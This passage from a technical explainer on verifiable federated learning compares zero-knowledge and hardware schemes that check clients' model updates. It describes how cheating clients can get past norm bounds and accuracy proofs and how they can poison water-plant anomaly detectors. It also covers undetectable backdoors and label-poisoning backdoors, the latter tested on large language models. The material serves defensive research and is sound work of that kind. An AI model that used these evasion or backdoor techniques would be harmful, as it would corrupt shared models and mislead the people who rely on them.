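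That second proof needs only a loose bound. Armadillo's prime has 253 bits, so for an update of 16,000 entries the proof only has to show that every number is below about 2¹¹⁸. The actual entries in Ma and colleagues' tests are at most 6. Ma and colleagues use an approximate proof, which always accepts small values, may accept somewhat larger ones, and rejects anything above a fixed multiple of the limit. It needs far less work than splitting every number into bits.

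Armadillo also limits the size of each entry, which takes longer because every entry needs its own equation. Multiplying both sides by 4 and adding 1 to the right-hand side makes three extra squares per entry enough. For an entry of 5 and a limit of 6, the equation is 4 · 25 + 6² + 3² + 0² = 4 · 36 + 1 = 145. The list of private numbers is four times as long as the update, whereas the proof for the whole norm adds only four numbers.

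#### What it costs

For an update with about 16,000 entries, Ma and colleagues measured these proving times on one thread of an Apple M4 processor:

- 5.8 seconds for the limit on each entry
- 2.1 seconds for the norm of the whole update
- 6.2 seconds for the main part of the noise
- 0.7 seconds for the masking

A client needs about 15 seconds in total and uploads 660 kB, about ten times the size of the update alone at four bytes per entry. Most of the extra data comes from the masked entries, which take 32 bytes each.

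Rizzini and colleagues list ACORN's costs for larger models, measured on a laptop processor:

| Model | Client's proving time | Time to check one client |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 3.9 s | 18 ms |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 17.4 s | 72 ms |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 75.6 s | 286 ms |
| Recurrent network, Shakespeare texts | 226 s | not reported |

These times fit the claim that the time required depends only on model size. ResNet-20 has about 4.4 times as many weights as LeNet-5 and takes 4.3 times as long, so both take 0.28 milliseconds per weight. At that rate, a water plant's detector with roughly 100,000 weights would need about 28 seconds per round, and a model with 10 million weights would need about 47 minutes.

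#### When a client fails the check

RoFL and the basic version of ACORN abort the training round if they detect a cheating client, so one attacker can block training indefinitely. A stronger version, ACORN-robust, identifies the cheaters and removes their updates. This takes 9 to 13 rounds of messages for 500 to 2,000 clients, compared with three for Armadillo.

Fewer rounds of messages matter because the aggregator waits for slow devices in each round, and a client that misses one deadline drops out. In Ma and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 clients, Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds, while ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341 seconds. ACORN-robust had no implementation, so they estimated its computing time from its operation counts.

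Armadillo protects privacy only if the aggregator follows the protocol. A dishonest aggregator could pair an honest client's encrypted share with the wrong commitment. A committee member would then complain, and its evidence would reveal the share. In the tested configuration, the protocol also assumes that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out.

### What a bounded update can still be

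Passing a norm bound doesn't show that any training took place. An update of all zeros has a norm of 0, so it passes every bound, and a client can collect the shared model each round without doing any work. Random numbers scaled to a norm of 5 also pass. An honest update with every sign flipped passes too, because its norm is unchanged, but it pushes the model in the wrong direction.

Targeted attacks can also fit within the bound. Lycklama and colleagues found that norm bounds offer limited protection against backdoors that target rare inputs, such as one that labels a particular airline's planes as trucks. Honest clients have few or no such images, so their updates do little to undo the attack.

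A client can also get around the bound through the weights in the average. Federations often weight each update by the size of the client's dataset, which the client reports itself. In the example with 40 clients, one that claims ten times as much data as each of the others gets 20% of the total weight instead of 2.5%. Its largest effect on the model rises from 0.125 to about 1. A commitment to the dataset that also fixes the number of examples would prevent this, although the client could still fill the dataset with invented examples.

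ByzSFL checks an update's direction in addition to using a norm bound. The aggregator trains on a small trusted dataset to get a reference update. Each client computes its own weight in the average from the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero, and proves that it did this correctly. The sign-flipped update would probably get a weight of zero. But a client that computes its own weight presumably has the reference, so it could submit the reference as its update and get a cosine similarity of 1.

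#### Proofs of accuracy

Other schemes have clients prove how well their model performs. Rizzini and colleagues describe VerifBFL, in which clients use Nova, a recursive proof system, to prove that their trained model reaches a certain accuracy. For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, proving takes 82 seconds and checking 0.64 seconds.

An accuracy proof rules out random updates, but it may not catch a client that returns the shared model unchanged. After the first few rounds, the shared model is already accurate, so this client will pass unless the threshold is higher than the shared model's own accuracy. Rizzini and colleagues suggest that an accuracy proof arguably prevents this kind of free-riding, which seems too generous. Clients in *ZK-HybridFL* use Groth16 to prove their model's loss, but Taherpour and Wang (2026) acknowledge that such a proof alone doesn't stop trivially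 small or unchanged updates, and they add further checks.

In ZK-HybridFL, each client measures the loss on a private batch of its own data. The client commits to the batch, but nothing shows that the examples are real or typical, so it could choose easy ones. Taherpour and Wang say that their system admits only correctly trained updates, but the basic proof covers a forward pass, not training.

The proof can also cover less than its name suggests. In *ZKP-FedEval*, Commey, Appiah and colleagues (2025) have clients prove that the shared model's loss on their data is below a threshold. Proving takes under half a second for an image classifier. They acknowledge that their circuit checks only the comparison with the threshold, not the forward pass that produces the loss, so a client could enter any value for the loss.

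### Proving that the aggregator averaged correctly

An aggregator can cheat too, by changing the average, leaving out a client, or sending different models to different clients. zkFL, a 2023 scheme that Rizzini and colleagues describe in detail, lets clients check the average. Each round has five steps:

1. Each client trains, commits to its update with a Pedersen commitment, signs the commitment, and sends the aggregator the update, the commitment's random padding, the commitment and the signature.
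2. The aggregator combines the updates into the new model. It also combines the commitments, which gives a commitment to the sum.
3. It proves with Halo2, a proof system that doesn't need a separate setup for each circuit, that the updates match their commitments, the signatures are valid and the result is the declared average.
4. It sends the new model and the combined commitment to the clients, and the proof to a blockchain. If the proof is valid, the blockchain records a hash of the combined commitment.
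5. Before training again, each client checks that the recorded hash matches what it received.

The aggregator sees every update in the clear, so zkFL doesn't provide the privacy that ACORN and Armadillo do. It also assumes that clients are honest. If one client submits a poisoned update, the aggregator can include it correctly and produce a valid proof.

| Scheme | Model | Clients | Time to prove | Time to check |
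|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | ResNet-18 | 32 | 15 min | 7.5 min |
| zkFL | ResNet-50 | 32 | 55 min | 27 min |
| VPFL | small convolutional network | 100 | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| VerifBFL | small convolutional network | 5 | 2.2 s | 0.5 s |

zkFL's proofs for ResNet-18 would take 25 hours over 100 rounds. Each is short, at 299 kB, but a client that checked the proof itself would need 7.5 minutes every round. The check would also be a lot of work for a blockchain.

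Fifteen minutes is surprisingly short for this proof. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so 32 updates contain about 350 million values. Adding them up takes no constraints in R1CS, so nearly all the work is checking that they match their commitments. The Pedersen hash used in Zcash takes about 2.7 constraints per bit by Grassi and colleagues' count, or about 86 for a 32-bit weight, which comes to about 30 billion constraints for all the updates. To finish in 15 minutes, the prover would have to handle over 30 million constraints per second on one older GPU. The measured proof may therefore cover less than the full statement, or commit to the weights in a more compact form.

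VPFL relies more on the fact that Pedersen commitments can be added together. Its clients publish commitments to their updates, and the aggregator proves that its result is consistent with their sum.

zkFDL, from 2024, uses Groth16. Its public inputs are the hash of each update, their sum and the final result, while the updates themselves stay in the witness. Hashes keep the updates off the public blockchain where a program checks the proof, and having fewer public inputs reduces the fee. For a small activity classifier, checking took about 1.4 million gas, Ethereum's unit for computing fees, with 10 clients and 1.8 million with 20. Each extra client therefore adds about 40,000 gas. Groth16 needs a pairing curve, so the December 2026 warning matters for this scheme.

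### Who took part, and who saw what

An aggregator could average correctly but use the wrong updates, so it also has to show whose updates it included. In zkFL and zkFDL, each client's commitment or hash is a public input, so a client can check whether the aggregator left out its update. This doesn't prevent the aggregator or an attacker from adding fake clients. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the 13 schemes fully solves that problem, which requires some outside control over who may join.

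With secure aggregation, leaving clients out is also a privacy risk, because the sum of very few updates reveals a lot about each of them. In Armadillo, a committee member stops if it receives shares from fewer than 90% of the invited clients, a threshold based on the assumed limits of 5% dropouts and 5% malicious clients.

Ma and colleagues cite an attack in which an aggregator can also get around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. A public record prevents this. In zkFL, the recorded hash takes only 32 bytes and about 20,000 gas, however large the model is. Ma and colleagues suggest an alternative that doesn't need a blockchain, in which each client sends the committee a hash of the model it received, and the committee excludes the clients whose hash differs from the majority's.

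## Tying an update to the data behind it

A client can prove that its data obey a rule and that its update is small without having trained on those data. In the one-weight model, suppose the shared weight is 3 and a client commits to the record x = 4, t = 14, which obeys a rule that t must lie between 10 and 20. Training on this record would raise the weight by 0.16. The client instead trains on x = 4, t = 2, which gives a gradient of 80 and an update of −0.8. It then proves that the committed record obeys the rule and that its update has a magnitude of at most 1. Both proofs are valid because both claims are true, but the update lowers the shared weight instead of raising it.

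Three statements are involved:

1. There is a dataset D that opens the commitment R and passes the data check.
2. There is an update u that opens the commitment C and stays within the bound.
3. There are a D that opens R and a u that opens C, and the declared algorithm, run on D from the current weights, gives u.

The data check and the bound share no private value, so a client can pair any honest dataset with any small update. Only the third statement covers both the dataset and the update. Rizzini and colleagues likewise find that, of their seven claims, only correct training relates an update to a dataset. The training proof must also open the same R as the data check, or the client could prove honest training on a different dataset.

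The gap is even wider in PA-FL Lite, where the plant commits to a batch of 1,024 rows, but each plant in the experiments trained on 4,734. The detector also reads normalised sliding windows of ten rows, so a proof would have to cover the normalisation and windowing as well as the training.

### What the gap is worth to an attacker

Nijsse and colleagues measured how much damage poisoned data can do, using records from SWaT, from a water distribution testbed called WADI, and from BATADAL, a simulated city network. The shared detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces new ones badly. The attackers train it on recordings of attacks so that it learns to reproduce those too and raises no alarm. In the SWaT test, three of the ten plants were malicious.

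The main measure is targeted recall, the share of rows from the chosen attacks that the detector flags. Nijsse and colleagues ran the full grid of seven aggregation rules and eight attacks only on SWaT, with three runs per combination. Four of the attacks corrupt the training data:

| Aggregation rule | How it treats updates | Poisoned updates admitted | Targeted recall lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
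| FedAvg | Takes a weighted average | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| Median | Takes the median for each weight | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 |
| Norm clipping | Shrinks large updates | 100% | 2.7 to 6.5 |
| FoolsGold | Penalises clients whose updates stay alike over many rounds | 73% to 100% | 4.0 and 6.0 in two of the attacks |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the extreme 20% for each weight | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with one trained on the server's clean data | 8% to 11% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
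| Krum | Keeps the one update closest to its neighbours | 0% | 9.2 |

Krum never selected a poisoned update, so its loss comes from discarding nine plants' updates. In the same grid, the physics check rejected every poisoned batch.

The other four attacks leave the data alone and tamper with the update, for example by flipping its sign or sending an update without training. The physics check admitted all of these clients. FedAvg lost 7.1 points to sign flips and 8.8 to enlarged updates, while FLTrust never lost more than 1.5. A federation therefore needs both a data check and a robust aggregation rule.

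The data check did not repeat its perfect score in the larger tests. Over 20 runs on SWaT, 3 of 60 batches with replayed attacks passed, as did 38 of 60 after the attackers adjusted their readings to satisfy the rules. On WADI, which has no usable mass balances, the check accepted 23.5% of batches whose flows had been scaled up by 30%. On BATADAL, all six adjusted batches passed.

The damage is also smaller and less consistent than it appears from the headline figures. Even without attackers, the detector flagged only about 20% of the targeted rows, and replayed attacks under FedAvg cut that to 13% on average over 20 runs. The 11.7-point loss that Nijsse and colleagues report is an average over only the 11 runs in which the loss was at least one point. The F1 score, a standard measure of overall detection, stayed at 0.77, so an operator who watched only that score would not have noticed the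 attack.

With the data check in place, FedAvg recovered 82% of the 11.7 points lost to poisoning, but this result assumes that every plant trains on the data it committed. The adaptive attackers in the experiment do this. They distort their poisoned readings to satisfy the rules, and under FedAvg the distortion alone removes 59% of the damage. An attacker could instead commit clean rows, which any working plant has, and train on the undistorted poison. It would pass the check and do the full 11.7 points of damage. The experiments therefore show what the data check could achieve if something else ensured that plants trained on their committed data.

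Until then, Nijsse and colleagues rely on robust aggregation. FLTrust did best in their tests, but it needs clean data on the server and has to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

### Proving the whole round

The most direct solution is to prove the training. Nijsse and colleagues call this prohibitive, but their detector is a fairly easy case. It consists of dense layers with roughly 100,000 weights and trains on mini-batches of 128 windows. By the formula for dense networks, a training step requires nearly 60 million R1CS constraints, about a fifth of the limit for Groth16 on BN254. Each plant passes over its data twice per round, which takes about 74 steps and requires about 4 billion constraints, so "billions" is correct for a plant's round but too high for one step. At the Groth16 speeds measured earlier, proving the round would take 20 to 47 hours.

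A sumcheck-based protocol should be much faster. *zkDL* suits this type of network and took an average of 0.84 seconds to prove each training step on a network a hundred times larger, with half the batch size. Proving 74 steps might therefore take a minute or two on a data-centre GPU. That estimate leaves out the plants' optimiser, Adam, which needs a square root and a division for every weight at every step.

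A proof of federated training also has to cover the other clients and the server. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that proves the local training steps and the central weight update, and uses a trusted auditor to address data authenticity. Anyone can check the result, and the proof reveals nothing further about the local datasets or the clients' intermediate models.

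The scheme uses a technique called commit-and-prove. Instead of putting the whole computation into one circuit, the parties commit to the values that several steps share, and a separate proof covers each step. The proofs fit together because they refer to the same commitments. In a toy version, the weight is 3 and two clients hold the records (4, 14) and (2, 8):

1. The auditor inspects both records and signs a commitment to each.
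2. Each client commits to its gradient, −16 for one and −8 for the other, and proves that it follows from the signed record and the committed weight.
3. The server averages the gradients to −12 and, with a learning rate of 0.01, proves that the new committed weight is 3.12.

If the first client trained on (4, 2), its gradient would be 80. To prove that gradient, it would need a commitment to (4, 2), which the auditor never signed. A physics check could be another proof about the same commitment as the training proof. PA-FL Lite commits with a Poseidon Merkle tree, so if the training proof used another type of commitment, the plant would also have to prove that both commit to the same rows.

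Because the steps are separate, the parties can prove them in parallel and replace one component without redesigning the rest. For LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s, Bontekoe and colleagues generate a 70 kB proof for one training round in about 150 seconds. They report that the proving time is similar to that of earlier systems and that the proof is 10 to 15 times smaller. They also avoid using Poseidon-style hashes to derive the verifier's random numbers, which removes one of the risks of recursive proofs.

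The usual version of LeNet has about 60,000 weights, close to the number in the water detector. GPT-2 has about 2,000 times as many, and Llama 4 Maverick has more than six million times as many. For proving, the difference in computation matters more than the difference in weights. LeNet needs about 0.4 million multiply-adds for a greyscale image, compared with 152.8 million for the VGG-11 network that Kaizen proved. A buyer comparing Falafel's 150 seconds with Kaizen's 15 minutes per step also needs to know how many clients and examples the round includes.

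The LoRA proofs of Akgül and colleagues include the same link in every step, but other schemes with similar names leave it out. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) prove that the aggregator excluded outliers and averaged the rest correctly, but take each client's weights as given.

### Signed records from hardware

Hardware can tie an update to its data with far less computing. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that can sign a statement about the code it ran. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) argue in *VerifiableFL* that the usual kind is a poor basis for such statements because it keeps secret keys in protected memory. Attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from that memory by observing side effects such as timing, and a client with a stolen key could forge its evidence.

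The proposed alternative, the exclave, protects code and data from tampering but doesn't try to hide them from the machine's operator. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. Every task in a training round runs in an exclave and produces a signed record containing hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. For a client's training task, the inputs are the shared model and the dataset, and the output is the updated model.

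An auditor joins the records into a graph by matching each task's output hashes with the next task's input hashes. If a client trains outside the exclave, no record matches the update it submits. If it trains inside the exclave on other data, the record contains a different dataset hash. A Merkle tree over the dataset's disk image also stops the client from changing the data while the task reads it.

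Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2 with four clients, each using one H100 GPU. The records and the exclaves reduced training throughput by less than 10%. Signing a record took 3 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte of input took 0.7 seconds. They report a general overhead of under 12%, but LeNet ran 29% slower because its training is so short that the fixed delays make up a larger share of the total time. Even that is far less than the overhead of Kaizen's proofs.

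In exchange, the verifier has to trust several things that a cryptographic proof avoids:

- The chip maker has to build the security processor correctly and keep its certificates valid. Rizzini and colleagues note that changing certificate chains complicate long-term audits.
- Nobody may physically extract the signing key. Guo and colleagues exclude such attacks because of their cost, but in a federation the suspected cheat may own the machine.
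- Someone has to read the approved code, because the signature shows only which program ran.
- The exclave itself doesn't fully exist yet. It needs changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, so the prototype imitates it with a virtual security chip, which gives slightly weaker protection.

The records also let an auditor detect cheating, but they don't prevent it. If the audit comes after training, the federation has to go back to a model from before the bad update and repeat the later rounds.

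### Re-running a few rounds

Nijsse and colleagues suggest a third option, which needs neither proofs of training nor special hardware. The aggregator picks some rounds at random, has the client reveal its batches, checks them against the commitment and repeats the training. For the water detector, this takes almost no computation, since training took less than a tenth of a second per plant per round in the simulation.

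Privacy is the main obstacle. Suppose the aggregator has a 10% chance of auditing each plant in every round. A plant that cheats in all 25 rounds has a 93% chance of being caught, but one that cheats only in the last round has a 90% chance of escaping. An honest plant also has a 93% chance of being audited at least once, and because the plants in these experiments train on the same rows every round, a single audit reveals its entire training set.

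A 2024 scheme by Rizzini and colleagues reduces this exposure by repeating the sampled training inside a trusted execution environment on the server. The clients need no special hardware, and checking a VGG-19 image classifier takes 21.4 seconds. But the server's environment has to keep the clients' data secret, so the attacks that Guo and colleagues designed exclaves to withstand become a problem again.

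### Correct training on bad data

A client can prove that it committed to its data and trained on exactly those data with the declared algorithm, but if the data are poisoned, the update is still poisoned. Rizzini and colleagues note that their own claims can all hold for a dataset that an attacker has carefully selected.

In the water experiments, Nijsse and colleagues cut genuine recordings into twelve segments and reordered them. The resulting sequence of events was false, but only 0.12% to 0.36% of rows broke a rule, because the data within each segment still obeyed physics. The rules also miss some real attacks. The nine SWaT rules cover 20 of the 35 recorded attacks, and the seven WADI rules cover 3 of 14.

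The certified devices that Lee and colleagues use stop a client from inventing data, but not from training on genuine readings of an attack. An attacker who controls a plant could tamper with the process, let the certified sensors record the result, and add the signed readings to the training set labelled as normal operation.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells applicants advice on which digits to change in their applications to get approved. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to use digital signatures to add such a backdoor to any classifier. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm limited to querying the original and backdoored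 models can find an input on which they differ.

They also give a stronger construction for two simpler families of models, whose hidden layer is random. Even a tester who examines all the weights and training data can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard. The trainer follows the declared algorithm on the declared data and tampers only with the random numbers.

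A proof of training would stop both attacks, provided it also covers the randomness used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them together. In federated learning, the clients need the same protection from the aggregator, which chooses the starting weights. If the aggregator derived those weights from a public seed, the clients could check them.

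These constructions therefore support the case for proving the training, but they don't show that poisoned data can be hidden equally well. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that it can't, because statistical tests can often pick out poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model the rule for which inputs are triggers, anyone with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover that rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this result.

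The result doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised, and the defender needs examples of the trigger. In a federation, those examples are in the attacker's private dataset, which the zero-knowledge proof hides. Clients could filter their data before training and prove that they did. In VerifiableFL, a filter for abusive text took 257 seconds per client and added 2% to the GPT-2 run. The auditor could confirm that training used the filtered data. But a filter removes only what its designers know to look for, and according to Nijsse and colleagues, a single water plant has almost no labelled recordings of attacks.
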